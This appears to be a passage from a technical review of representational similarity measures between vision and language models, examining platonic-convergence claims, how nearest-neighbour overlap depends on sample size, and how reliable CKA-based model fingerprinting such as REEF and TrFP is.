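At both fixed depths, the calibrated trend was positive in every family. The baselines often rose with size here too, but the scores rose faster. For example, the average score of the middle layers rose from 0.184 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 model to 0.227 in the 13-billion-parameter model, while the threshold rose from 0.052 to 0.067. This gives calibrated scores of about 0.14 and 0.17.

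For LLaMA-1, then, whether models converge depends on which layers are compared. The middle and last layers of the larger models resemble vision models more closely than those of the smaller models do, even when measured with debiased CKA, but the best-matching layers do not. A claim of convergence could refer to either, and the maximum similarity across layers tests only the best-matching ones.

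Width does not explain the increase at fixed depth. When Shi and colleagues reduced every model to its first 128 principal components, the BLOOMZ trend stayed the same in the middle layers and fell only from 0.92 to 0.85 in the last layers.

One result at a fixed depth favours Gröger and colleagues. When Shi and colleagues looked at the size of the vision model instead of the language model, last-layer mKNN rose with size (a trend of 0.71), but CKA minus its chance baseline did not (−0.04). This comparison involved no search over layers, so calibrating a maximum cannot always explain the contrast between neighbour-based and distance-based results.

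### How strong the evidence is

A family of three models can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect trend has a one-in-six probability of arising by chance. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results therefore cannot be statistically significant on their own. Averaging over 17 vision models does not help, because all 17 comparisons use the same three language models. BLOOMZ has five sizes, but Shi and colleagues worked out their explanation after seeing its result.

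They had planned a confirmatory test only for the Pythia family, predicting that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10. It fell by 0.03. This failure does not contradict the mechanism, which removes a trend only if the baseline rises as fast as the score, but it does show how little the mechanism can predict beforehand. The effective dimensions of the separate models were enough to forecast Pythia's thresholds, but not how fast the scores would rise.

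Results from the four families also do not establish why larger models score higher. Size, depth and width increase together in LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 model was trained on more text than the smaller ones. Pythia allows a cleaner comparison because all its models were trained on the same text in the same order.

Shi and colleagues pooled the families and calculated the correlation between CKA and language ability for 187 pairs, formed from the same vision models and 11 language models. Puzzlingly, calibration lowered it only from 0.50 to 0.40, compared with a drop from 0.86 to 0.45 in the study by Gröger and colleagues. The correlation for mKNN stayed at 0.51. The difference between the CKA and mKNN declines has a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.24, so it is not certain that CKA loses more of its trend than mKNN does on these models.

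The two studies disagree on debiased CKA. Shi and colleagues used the same estimator but found almost no change, from 0.37 to 0.36, and could not explain the earlier study's fall from 0.65 to −0.01. Until someone explains that fall, it is poor evidence against convergence.

### A normalization step that reverses the trend

All these results depend on how the researchers prepared the activations. The later studies kept Huh and colleagues' cut-off for the largest activations, a single value for each model based on the 95th percentile of the absolute activations. Shi and colleagues found that leaving out this cut-off can turn a rising trend into a falling one.

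In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, after subtracting the chance baseline, CKA had a trend of 0.70 with the cut-off and −1.00 without it. The mKNN trend fell from 0.84 to −0.92. Without the cut-off, CKA fell at every step in size for all 17 vision models and was about a tenth as high, at 0.007 to 0.014 instead of 0.113 to 0.130. A likely reason is that a few very large activations, which have little to do with the content of the images, then dominate the language model's representation.

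The layer maximum changes as well:

| Family | Plug-in CKA without the cut-off, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.43 | −0.09 |
| LLaMA-1 | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| OpenLLaMA | −0.26 | −0.62 |
| Pythia | 0.68 | −0.06 |

In LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, the raw scores now fall as model size increases, so there is no increase for calibration to hide. The trend that previously remained in Pythia disappears, although this result depends mostly on its largest model.

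Large activations are part of what the network computes, so reducing them changes the representation, but leaving them in can make the score depend on a handful of units. Shuffling cannot show which version is correct, because it is applied after the researcher has prepared the representation. The reversal of mKNN is the more troubling one, because agreement on neighbours was the part of the convergence claim that had held up after calibration. These reversals come from one family at one depth, so they do not refute that claim, but a study that reports a size trend under only one normalization omits an important check.

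### Testing for a relation and ranking models

The permutation test for whether two models are related at all stays valid whichever layers set the threshold. The finding that all 204 pairs of vision and language models share some structure therefore still holds.

However, the test can miss related layers. If a late layer pair scores 0.15 against a baseline of 0.05 while the first layers have a baseline of 0.20, the maximum will look unremarkable even though the late layers are clearly related. Debiased CKA is better suited to this search because its shuffled scores have the same mean and standard deviation for every layer pair.

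A valid test is not enough to rank models, because most of the 204 pairs have the same p-value. The calibrated maximum of plug-in CKA varies between pairs, but a model can drop in a ranking based on it because an unrelated layer acquired more effective dimensions. To claim that one model resembles a vision network more than another does, a researcher would do better to compare debiased scores, both for the best layer pair and for layers chosen in advance. If the two comparisons disagree, as they do for LLaMA-1, the researcher has to say which layers the claim is about.

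## How shared neighbours depend on the number of inputs

Agreement on nearest neighbours held up better after calibration than the rest of the convergence claim. The studies behind it used about 1,000 captioned images, so an image's ten nearest neighbours made up about 1% of the set. Among 15 million images, the ten nearest are fewer than one in a million. The nearest 1% can be the same in two models even if the few closest images differ.

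### What a neighbour means in a small set

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a car. A small collection may contain only one other car. That car is the nearest neighbour in a vision model because nothing else looks similar, and its caption is the nearest neighbour in a language model because no other caption mentions a car. With millions more images, both models have closer neighbours available. The nearest neighbour in the vision model is now a car photographed in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same model of car, whatever the pose. Both neighbours are sensible, but they no longer belong to the same image-caption pair, so the overlap falls.

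Agreement on broad categories is enough to produce the published scores. Suppose two models sort 1,024 images into the same 16 equal categories and agree on nothing finer. Each image then has 63 others in its category, and both models draw its ten neighbours from those 63. The expected overlap is 10/63, or 0.16, which is the highest score that Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models. With 15 million images in the same 16 categories, the expected overlap falls to 0.00001, although the models agree as much as before. If k is instead set to one neighbour per hundred inputs, the overlap stays at 0.16 for any number of inputs.

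Even a small set of inputs can show whether two models share structure finer than a few categories. If categories alone produced an overlap of 0.135 with ten neighbours, the overlap with one neighbour would be a tenth of that, about 0.014. Koepke and colleagues measured 0.135 with ten neighbours and 0.058 with one, so the two models they compared also shared some finer structure.

### From 1,024 inputs to 15 million

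Those two models were DINOv2, a vision network, and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA. Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as queries and enlarged only the collection searched for neighbours, first to 1 million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from LAION, a dataset of captioned web images.

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
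| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

With k = n/100, which means 10 neighbours in the smallest collection and 150,000 in the largest, the overlap stayed about the same.

Overlap fell much less between models of the same modality. At every set size up to 1 million inputs, two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of the queries, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so for 35% to 45%. Models from one family share much of their training, so DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP are a fairer comparison. They agreed less often, but their overlap also fell by no more than half, while the overlap between vision and language models fell about fiftyfold.

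The overlap still fell when the researchers searched again for the best layer pair at each sample size and subtracted the score expected from shuffled captions. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words raised the overlap, but it still fell. Larger models and models from other families showed the same pattern, as did smaller experiments that paired text with video and with audio.

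Chance cannot explain the overlap that remains. A score of 0.008 among 15 million inputs is about 12,000 times the chance baseline, compared with 14 times for the original score among 1,024. Koepke and colleagues reply that this ratio is irrelevant because identical representations would agree at every scale. Most of the remaining matches they examined in the large collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture shifted by a few pixels, so 0.008 may overstate how much fine structure the models share.

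These results change what the calibrated findings mean. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods, but their neighbourhoods contained roughly 1% of the inputs or more, a scale that Koepke and colleagues consider coarse. Koepke and colleagues found that stronger language models shared more neighbours with DINOv2 among 1,024 inputs. This advantage disappeared among 1 million inputs with k = 10, but returned with k = n/100.

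### Why the overlap falls

The representations of the 1,024 queries do not change when the collection grows, so the models cannot have become less alike. Shi and colleagues argue that the fall in shared neighbours comes at least partly from a change of scale.

The argument counts the inputs that cross a boundary around a query. In the first model, this boundary just encloses the query's k nearest neighbours. The second model places every input at a slightly different distance, so some of these neighbours fall outside its boundary and other inputs fall inside. Both models' neighbour lists have length k, so each neighbour that leaves is replaced by one that enters. At a boundary where the expected numbers of inputs leaving and entering both equal κ, the expected number of replaced neighbours is within √(κ/2) of κ. With more inputs and the same k, the boundary moves closer to the query, and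 differences in distance that had little effect before can move most of the neighbours across it.

For example, suppose the first model places its inputs evenly along a line 1,000 units long, and the second shifts each input by a random amount of up to 2 units in either direction. With 1,000 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours lie within about 5 units. The shifts move few of them out of the ten nearest, and the overlap is about 0.87. With 100,000 inputs, the ten nearest lie within 0.05 units. The shifts scatter them among hundreds of other inputs, and the overlap drops to about 0.025. If 1,000 neighbours are compared instead of ten, they again lie within about 5 units, and the overlap returns to about 0.87.

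In real representations, the boundary moves inward much more slowly, because inputs differ in many directions at once. When Koepke and colleagues went from 1,024 to 1 million inputs, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA. In both models, this corresponds to a nearest neighbour only about 30% closer.

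#### How fast it falls for different pairs

Shi and colleagues conjecture that, as inputs are added, the overlap rises towards 1 if two models differ locally only in scale. They expect it to level off if one representation is a smooth distortion of the other, and to fall to zero if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. They have not proved these claims.

They then measured the overlap at k = 10 on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. The table gives the slope of the logarithm of the overlap against the logarithm of the number of inputs, so a slope of −1 means that doubling the inputs halves the overlap.

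| Pair | Median slope | Overlap left after doubling the inputs | Overlap left after a 64-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seeds of one language model | −0.01 | 99% | 96% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 86% | 42% |
| Vision model and language model | −0.57 | 67% | 9% |
| Unrelated models | −1.00 | 50% | 2% |

For the vision–language pairs, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The slope for two seeds shows that a larger set does not by itself lower the overlap. How fast the overlap falls therefore depends on the two models, and the measurements support Koepke and colleagues on this point.

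A slope of −0.57 means that vision and language models keep agreeing on finer distinctions as inputs are added, though on a shrinking share of them. It therefore does not support the stronger reading that the models share only broad categories. In the example with 16 categories, where that reading holds, the overlap is proportional to 1/n once the categories are large, so the slope is −1, the same as for unrelated models. The figures of Koepke and colleagues for 1,024 and 15 million pairs correspond to an even shallower slope of about −0.29, but near-duplicates and the switch from Wikipedia to web images make that number harder to interpret.

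Both the level of overlap and the slope depend on the layer. The slopes in the table come from layers halfway through each network. In an exploratory analysis, Shi and colleagues took the vision features from the last layer instead. The median overlap with language models among 1,024 inputs rose from 0.043 to 0.144, and the slope became −0.42.

The proof about crossings holds for any pair of models that meets its assumptions, but predicting a slope from it requires an estimate of how the models' distances differ. Shi and colleagues planned to test such predictions on real models, but cancelled the test because every estimator they tried failed a preliminary check on simulated data. The measured slopes therefore fit the explanation but do not confirm it.

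The practical prediction was more accurate. At the same ratio k/n, the median overlaps for 10 and for 100 neighbours differed by at most 4%, but the difference reached 19% for a single neighbour. A second experiment, which used sentence encoders instead of the language models, met a stability criterion that the researchers had set in advance. Scores from sets of different sizes are therefore roughly comparable if k/n is the same and k is at least about 10.

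### Several captions for one image

The overlap can also fall sharply because each image has many captions, or each caption many images, even if the representations don't disagree. Koepke and colleagues took a dataset with 11 generated captions for each image and added the captions one at a time. The overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008. When they instead added images until each caption had 12, it fell from 0.119 to 0.012.

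The overlap falls because each list has only ten places. Once a picture has 11 captions, a language model that recognises captions of the same picture fills all ten places with the other captions of that picture. The vision model has only one copy of the picture, so it lists ten different pictures. The overlap is then zero even if both models arrange the pictures identically.

Distance-based measures barely changed when captions were added. CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50, and RSA between 0.37 and 0.40. The overlap was also stable when the researchers compared all inputs within a fixed radius and counted the captions of one picture as a single item. They therefore treat the fall in shared neighbours as a limitation of that measure, not as evidence that the models differ.

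It may nevertheless contribute to the fall in shared neighbours among 15 million inputs. Large web collections contain many photographs that could share a caption. The filter removed only word-for-word repeats, so groups of nearly equivalent captions could still fill the language model's list of neighbours.

### Spanning trees are mostly nearest-neighbour links

The evidence that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods also depends on scale. It comes from You and colleagues, who found that the overlap between spanning trees rose with model size, much as mKNN did.

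When the two models also had to agree on distances, the similarity between their trees remained significant less often than the similarity between their neighbour lists. Under the strictest setting, 90% of the 204 vision–language pairs still had significantly related neighbours, but only 40% had significantly related trees. The pattern was similar for 143 pairs of video and language models.

About 88% of the tree links that vision and language models share join an input to its nearest neighbour. Such links always make up at least half of a tree, because every input is linked to its nearest neighbour and one link can do this for at most two inputs. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 85% of the language models' trees, so a random selection of links from those trees would give a figure close to 88%. The 88% therefore does not show that the models agree especially well on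 nearest neighbours.

Only the remaining links can show agreement on how separate groups of inputs connect. A tree over 2,047 inputs had about 300 such links. On average, a vision model and a language model shared about 5 of them halfway through the networks and 11 at the last layer, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. With so few shared links per pair, it is hard to establish a trend with model size.

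Most links in a tree join nearest neighbours, so the overlap between two trees should also fall as inputs are added. Trees that agree over 1,024 inputs, the number that You and colleagues used for images and captions, may not agree over millions.

### Do stronger language models still share more neighbours?

Koepke and colleagues tested the trend claimed by Huh and colleagues on newer language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and k = 10. On six benchmarks, they fitted a line relating benchmark score to overlap with DINOv2 in 19 models from the original study, then used it to predict the overlap of 36 newer models. An R² of 1 means the line predicted perfectly, 0 means it did no better than guessing the newer models' average overlap, and a negative value means it did worse.

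| Benchmark | R² for the 19 older models | R² for the 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (commonsense completion) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| WikiText (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logical reasoning) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The original trend extends partly to newer models when ability is measured by text prediction, but not when it is measured by knowledge or reasoning. Instruction tuning is not the cause, because the trend also failed to hold for newer models without it. With calibrated CKA and RSA, the prediction failed on all six benchmarks.

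A negative R² shows that the old line no longer fits. This would happen whether the overlap had levelled off or was still rising but more slowly, although Koepke and colleagues see signs of levelling off in their plots. For GSM8K, MMLU and LogiQA2, the line fitted even the older models poorly, so its failure on newer ones is not very surprising.

#### Better captions

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) found a clearer trend with more detailed captions. The study compared 21 language models, old and new, with DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, again using 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours. The correlation between MMLU accuracy and the best overlap across layers was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pairs, 0.26 on CC3M, which has short synthetic captions, and 0.66 on DOCCI, which has long, detailed captions written by people. Calibration did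 not change the DOCCI correlation.

Length alone does not explain the difference. After a language model shortened the DOCCI captions to about a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59. The researchers suggest that captions have to be clean and describe what is visible, which is plausible because a Wikipedia caption often names a place or person without describing the picture. But with only 21 models, the 95% intervals are about 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI and 0.03 to 0.74 for Wikipedia, so the effect of the captions is less certain than it appears from the two correlations.

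The two studies conflict less than their conclusions imply. A correlation across older and newer models can remain positive even after the newer ones have levelled off. Both studies also found no trend among newer models when they measured ability by arithmetic. Herbst and colleagues saw no consistent correlation with GSM8K scores on any set of captions. They did recover a trend on DOCCI, but because they compared the nearest 1% of inputs, it is again a trend in coarse agreement.

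#### Pairs with a known relation

Herbst and colleagues also give reference pairs for judging how large an overlap is. Three of their systems learned from matched images and texts. On the Wikipedia pairs, the overlap between the image and text halves was 0.08 for SigLIP 2, 0.20 for CLIP and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding. The overlap was 0.14 between DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B, which were not trained to match each other, and 0.54 between two vision models.

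Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong or weak agreement. By this comparison, it is ordinary for a vision–language pair and low for two models of the same modality. Better captions raise agreement considerably. On DOCCI, some separately trained pairs exceeded 0.3, slightly more than CLIP's 0.29, while Qwen3-VL-Embedding reached 0.45. These comparisons apply to 1,024 inputs. The ranking could differ with millions, because the overlap falls at different rates for different pairs as inputs are added.

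### Testing fine detail with few inputs

Comparing representations in fine detail requires inputs that closely resemble each other, which can come from a large collection or from a narrow one. For example, a thousand photographs of cars would test finer distinctions than a thousand photographs of varied subjects.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) used this approach to compare DINOv2 with two text encoders. It divided images and captions into clusters, then measured agreement once on the cluster centres and once on inputs within a single cluster. Agreement was substantially stronger across the centres, for two datasets and four similarity measures. Every comparison used the same number of points, so set size cannot explain the difference. This is good independent evidence that vision and language models agree more on coarse structure than on fine structure.

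Koepke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on ImageNet with generated captions, some of 1,000 words or more. They kept only the main directions of each representation and correlated the distances between images. Agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest. For two models of the same modality, restoring the rest made almost no difference. The smaller directions therefore contain structure that models share within a modality but not across modalities.

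One of their results fits less well, because vision–language agreement was about as high within categories as between them when measured against agreement between two vision models. Within single ImageNet classes, it reached 77% to 85% of the level between two vision models. For the average positions of the classes, it was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar vision pair. Detailed captions may have helped, because they describe differences between two dogs that a short Wikipedia caption would leave out.

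A score well above chance on 1,024 varied inputs is therefore good evidence that two models are related and group many inputs alike. With k = 1, such a set can test whether the models agree on the nearest thousandth of the inputs, but not how they arrange inputs that are more alike than that. Likewise, if larger models share more of the nearest 1%, their agreement on finer distinctions may have stayed the same.

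## Language models compared on a few hundred prompts

Researchers often compare two language models on only a few hundred prompts, although the layers have thousands of units. With so few prompts and so many units, plug-in CKA is close to 1 even for random data. This error could do the most harm in model fingerprinting, where a high score may support the accusation that one developer built a model on another's weights.

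### Two hundred prompts as a fingerprint

Developers usually release model weights under a licence, but some users have passed off a fine-tuned copy as their own model. Comparing the weights directly exposes a lightly modified copy, but it can fail if the copier prunes the model, reorders its units or trains it for long enough. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares activations instead. It gives the original and the suspect model the same 200 prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and computes plug-in linear CKA between their layer-18 activations. The higher the score, the more likely the suspect model is to derive from the original.

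Models derived from Llama-2-7b had an average similarity to it of 0.997, while unrelated models, such as Mistral-7b, averaged 0.222. Among the derived models, Llemma-7b scored 0.996 even though its developers had trained it on another 700 billion tokens.

Two independent sets of random noise with 4,096 units each would have scored 0.95 on 200 prompts. The unrelated models scored far less, so the variance in layer 18 must lie in few directions. If their chance baseline was no higher than their score, their effective dimension was at most about 57. Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of prompts from 10 to 1,000. The scores of the derived models stayed near 1, while those of the unrelated models fell gradually and settled below 0.2. Zhang and colleagues concluded that models that differ more need more samples, but the bias of plug-in CKA would produce the same curve.

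One of their successes is doubtful for a different reason. FuseLLM-7b starts from the weights of Llama-2-7b and learns from the outputs of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its CKA was 0.9996 with Llama-2, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT, and Zhang and colleagues counted all three as correctly identified sources. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and FuseLLM is less than 2 degrees from Llama-2. On the same prompts and layers, Llama-2 must therefore score between 0.65 and 0.69 with OpenLLaMA and between 0.60 and 0.64 with MPT, although it derives from neither. The scores for a second merged model, FuseChat, match those of three pruned models in the same table to four decimals, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

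### Random data and real models

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, published in October 2026, tested the method first on random data and then on real models. For two independent tables of normal noise, plug-in CKA rose with width and fell with the number of inputs. At 200 inputs and 8,192 units, plug-in CKA was 0.976, matching the baseline formula d/(n + d), while debiased CKA was 0.001.

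This demonstration shows an error that could occur with 200 prompts, but the error is much smaller in real models. The same study compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Mistral-7b and Qwen2.5-7b. It followed REEF's settings and treated only the two versions of the same model as related.

| Data, 200 inputs | Plug-in CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
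| Random noise, 8,192 units | 0.976 | 0.001 |
| Unrelated language models, average | 0.718 | 0.646 |
| Base and instruction-tuned version, average | 0.843 | 0.801 |

Either pair of averages for the real models implies a chance baseline of about 0.2, or an effective dimension of about 50. Most of the 0.718 is therefore real similarity. Debiasing also can't do much to separate the two groups, because if all pairs have about the same baseline, it stretches the scale without changing the order of the scores. The groups still overlapped after debiasing, with the base version of Qwen3-1.7b scoring 0.674 with its instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7b.

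The similarity between unrelated models seems to come largely from training. Across the seven base models, debiased CKA averaged 0.69, and no pair scored below 0.61. After the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46.

### Were the verdicts wrong?

In its largest test, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* applied REEF to 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, classifying a pair as related if its plug-in score was at least 0.5. REEF classified every pair as related, including all the unrelated ones.

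These misclassifications involve real models, but they depend on the threshold of 0.5. *REEF* uses that value only as the boundary between two colours in a table of scores, and nobody had calibrated it on newer models. The unrelated pairs averaged 0.728 and the related pairs 0.889, so with a higher threshold many of the unrelated pairs would have been correctly classified as unrelated.

Several studies have measured how well REEF ranks pairs, which doesn't require a threshold. They usually report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, tested 22 models whose direct parent is documented. REEF had an AUC of 0.968 for telling the parent from models of other families. It ranked the parent first in 15 of the 22 cases and among the top three in 21. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports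 an AUC of 0.987 for 36 models derived from Llama-2-7b and 33 unrelated ones. *SELF* (2025) reports a lower AUC, 0.878, on a benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages.

REEF's scores therefore do help show whether one model was derived from another, but an accusation requires a low false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, REEF found only 63% of the derived models in *SELF*'s test. In *AttnDiff*'s test, REEF caught all 36 derived models at the most lenient of four thresholds, but it also wrongly flagged 19 of the 33 unrelated ones. At a stricter threshold, it flagged none of the unrelated models but missed 8 of the derived ones.

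The scores have been hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues reported 0.93 to 0.97 for five pruned versions of Llama-2-7b, but the October 2026 rerun gave 0.42 to 0.67, so the 0.5 threshold would have missed one of the five. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) found that REEF's heatmaps for Llama-3.2-3B looked nearly the same whether it was compared with a fine-tuned copy, a smaller model from the same family or an unrelated Qwen model.

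Differences in how the data were prepared may explain part of the disagreement. Zeng and colleagues divided each unit's activations by their standard deviation, which they describe as REEF's convention, although the formula in *REEF* only subtracts the mean. Dividing usually raises the chance baseline, and it also means that rotating a representation beforehand can change its score.

### Fingerprinting the path through the layers

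The alternative in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, called TrFP, compares how each model changes its representation from layer to layer. If hₗ is the activation vector for the last token of a prompt after l layers, TrFP calculates three numbers for each prompt and layer:

- the relative size of the layer's update, ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖
- the change in that relative size since the previous layer
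- the distance travelled from the starting point, ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

It then subtracts each number's average over the prompts at that layer and divides by a common scale. The subtraction removes what all prompts share, such as a large update in the last layer. The score is the cosine between the two models' triples for the same prompt at matching relative depth, averaged over prompts and layers.

TrFP averaged 0.887 on the same 98 related pairs and 0.248 on the same 672 unrelated pairs, and a threshold of 0.5 classified every pair correctly. The researchers also attacked the method by fine-tuning two models to lower their TrFP scores. The scores fell towards −1 on the prompts used for the attack but stayed above 0.5 on prompts the attacker had not seen.

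These results are promising, but they come from the study in which the method was designed, and its combination of three numbers was chosen on the same kinds of test. Unrelated models also scored 0.248 on average, which suggests that they respond to some of the same properties of a prompt, perhaps its length. Shuffling the prompts would show how much of that score is due to chance.

### A base model and its fine-tuned version

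The fingerprinting studies also compare models before and after fine-tuning. Besides the seven base and instruction-tuned pairs, *FNF* (2026) reports a CKA score of 0.988 between Llama-2-7B and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.923 between Qwen2.5-7B and a fine-tuned version. The chat version of Llama-2-7B scored between 0.74 and 0.998 with four fine-tuned variants, and 0.37 and 0.42 with two models of the same architecture that other developers trained from scratch.

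Finite-sample bias matters little for judging whether two models are related when their score is close to 1. With a chance baseline of 0.2, debiasing lowers a plug-in score of 0.995 only to 0.994. The bias matters more for measuring how much fine-tuning changed a model, because that change is measured by the distance from 1. Plug-in CKA understates this distance by a fraction about equal to the chance baseline, or about a fifth when the baseline is 0.2. In the seven base and instruction-tuned pairs, the average distance from 1 was 0.157 before debiasing and 0.199 after it. With a baseline of 0.95, as for random noise, plug-in CKA would understate the distance by 95%.

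None of these figures isolates safety training. Instruction-tuned models have usually learned to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests in the same process. Some derived models in *AttnDiff* were tuned with PPO and DPO, which developers often use for safety training, but REEF's AUC also covers pruned and merged models.

### Three other comparisons from 2026

Outside fingerprinting, researchers use similarity scores to study whether language models reason alike or work well together. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 instruction-tuned models on reasoning problems and repeated part of the analysis with two larger ones. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 models playing games in pairs. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment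 Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models on sentences with controlled differences.

| | Usama and Chang | Potter and colleagues | Wu and Khosla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 800, with 201 and 224 in the main comparison | 817 to 1,319 | 150 sentences, or groups of 50, in the controlled sets |
| Width | about 1,500 to 5,100 | about 1,150 to 8,200 | no effect on the average chance score |
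| Estimator | plug-in linear CKA | plug-in linear CKA, checked with unbiased versions | RSA on pairs of different inputs |
| Layers | several, depending on the analysis | average over all layer pairs | next to last |
| Controls | untrained models, mKNN, SVCCA, permutation tests | separate effect for each model, plus family, tokenizer and size | several weightings and measures |

#### Hard and easy questions

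Usama and Chang found that the models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed. Average CKA was 0.897 on 201 hard problems (solved by at most four of the 14 models) and 0.830 on 224 easy ones (solved by at least ten).

Plug-in CKA inflates the smaller set's score more, but these sets are too close in size for that to explain the gap. If both had the same effective dimension, the bias could contribute at most 0.03. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584, and chance accounts for no more than 0.05 of either figure. In four base models, the hard set had 173 problems and the easy set 100, so the bias should have inflated the easy set's score more. The hard set still scored higher, at 0.962 against 0.827. The difference is therefore probably not an artefact of sample size.

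The overall gap in CKA between hard and easy problems may still come partly from the mixture of problems. The researchers drew equal numbers of problems from four datasets, but the hard and easy sets contain different shares of each, and the datasets differ in format and length. CKA was higher for hard problems by 0.110 in science, 0.084 in questions about misconceptions and 0.007 in commonsense completion, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These four differences average only 0.02, less than a third of the overall gap.

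The differences within datasets are also more susceptible to bias, because each dataset has only 200 problems to divide into three levels of difficulty. With a true CKA of 0.7 and an effective dimension of 30, for example, the plug-in score would be 0.83 on 40 problems and 0.76 on 120. Computing debiased CKA on sets of equal size would show how much of the contrast between mathematics and the other subjects is real. CKA was 0.912 on the five problems that all 14 models solved, but this is almost no evidence of similarity, because noise would score nearly 1 on so few problems.

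Another result conflicts with the October 2026 study. Usama and Chang found higher CKA between untrained models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612), as in the comparison of Qwen2 with FLAN-T5, and concluded that much of the similarity comes from architecture. Random noise with the same widths as these models would score between 0.66 and 0.86 on 800 inputs, so chance could account for much of the untrained score. But the untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours (0.592 against 0.435), and chance adds almost nothing to that measure. This suggests the untrained models were related, at least on this mixture of four prompt formats. With debiased CKA and prompts from TruthfulQA alone, training raised the similarity. Running both estimators on both sets of prompts would show whether the estimator or the prompts cause the disagreement.

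Usama and Chang also report that CKA drops from 0.875 to 0.274 after the first layer where a simple classifier can predict whether the model will answer correctly. The inputs are the same on both sides of that layer, so the number of inputs can't explain the drop by itself. The choice of layers might explain it, since another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers.

#### Models that play games together

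Potter and colleagues computed CKA on a separate set of texts before any game began. Across 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself, more similar pairs cooperated better and produced less varied writing. In a game where one model guesses a word from the other's hint, the predicted number of correct guesses was 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar one.

Inflation is unlikely to have created this pattern, because the trends also held with unbiased CKA. The regression also reduces the effect of any inflation. Averaged over all layer pairs, the chance baseline is the product of two numbers, one for each model. The regression includes a separate general level of performance for each model, which absorbs much of any advantage from a high baseline.

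The size of the effect is less certain. With controls for identical models, shared family, shared tokenizer and difference in size, moving from the least to the most similar pair raised cooperation by 0.06 standard deviations and lowered the variety of responses by 0.087. Both effects are statistically significant but small, although part of the standard deviation may reflect differences between games. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also cooperate better because of something else they share, such as training data.

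#### Nearby and distant sentences

The RSA scores of Wu and Khosla average zero for shuffled data, so they need no correction for width. Over all pairs of sentences from web text, the two models' distances had a rank correlation of about 0.53. For only the pairs that were very close together in at least one model, the correlation fell to about 0.10.

That selection creates a spurious difference. If two models are unrelated, a pair of sentences that is close in one is usually at an ordinary distance in the other. Among the selected pairs, a small distance in one model therefore goes with a larger distance in the other, and for very small neighbourhoods the expected correlation is about −0.6. Compared with that baseline, a correlation of 0.10 is considerable agreement. A second version of the test multiplies a weight based on closeness in one model by a weight based on closeness in the other,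 which keeps the expected correlation for unrelated models at zero. This version also showed weaker agreement among nearby sentences, so the conclusion probably holds, but the first version exaggerates it.

### Similar representations, different answers

A high score can be correct and still be a poor guide to how two models will behave. For each pair of models, Usama and Chang separated the problems where both gave the same answer from those where they differed. CKA in the middle layers averaged 0.906 on problems with the same answer and 0.951 on problems with different answers. Plug-in CKA may have distorted this comparison, because the sizes of the two groups vary from pair to pair, but it is harder to attribute the high scores themselves to that distortion. Even with a chance baseline of 0.5, the score of 0.951 for problems with different answers would still be about 0.90 after debiasing.

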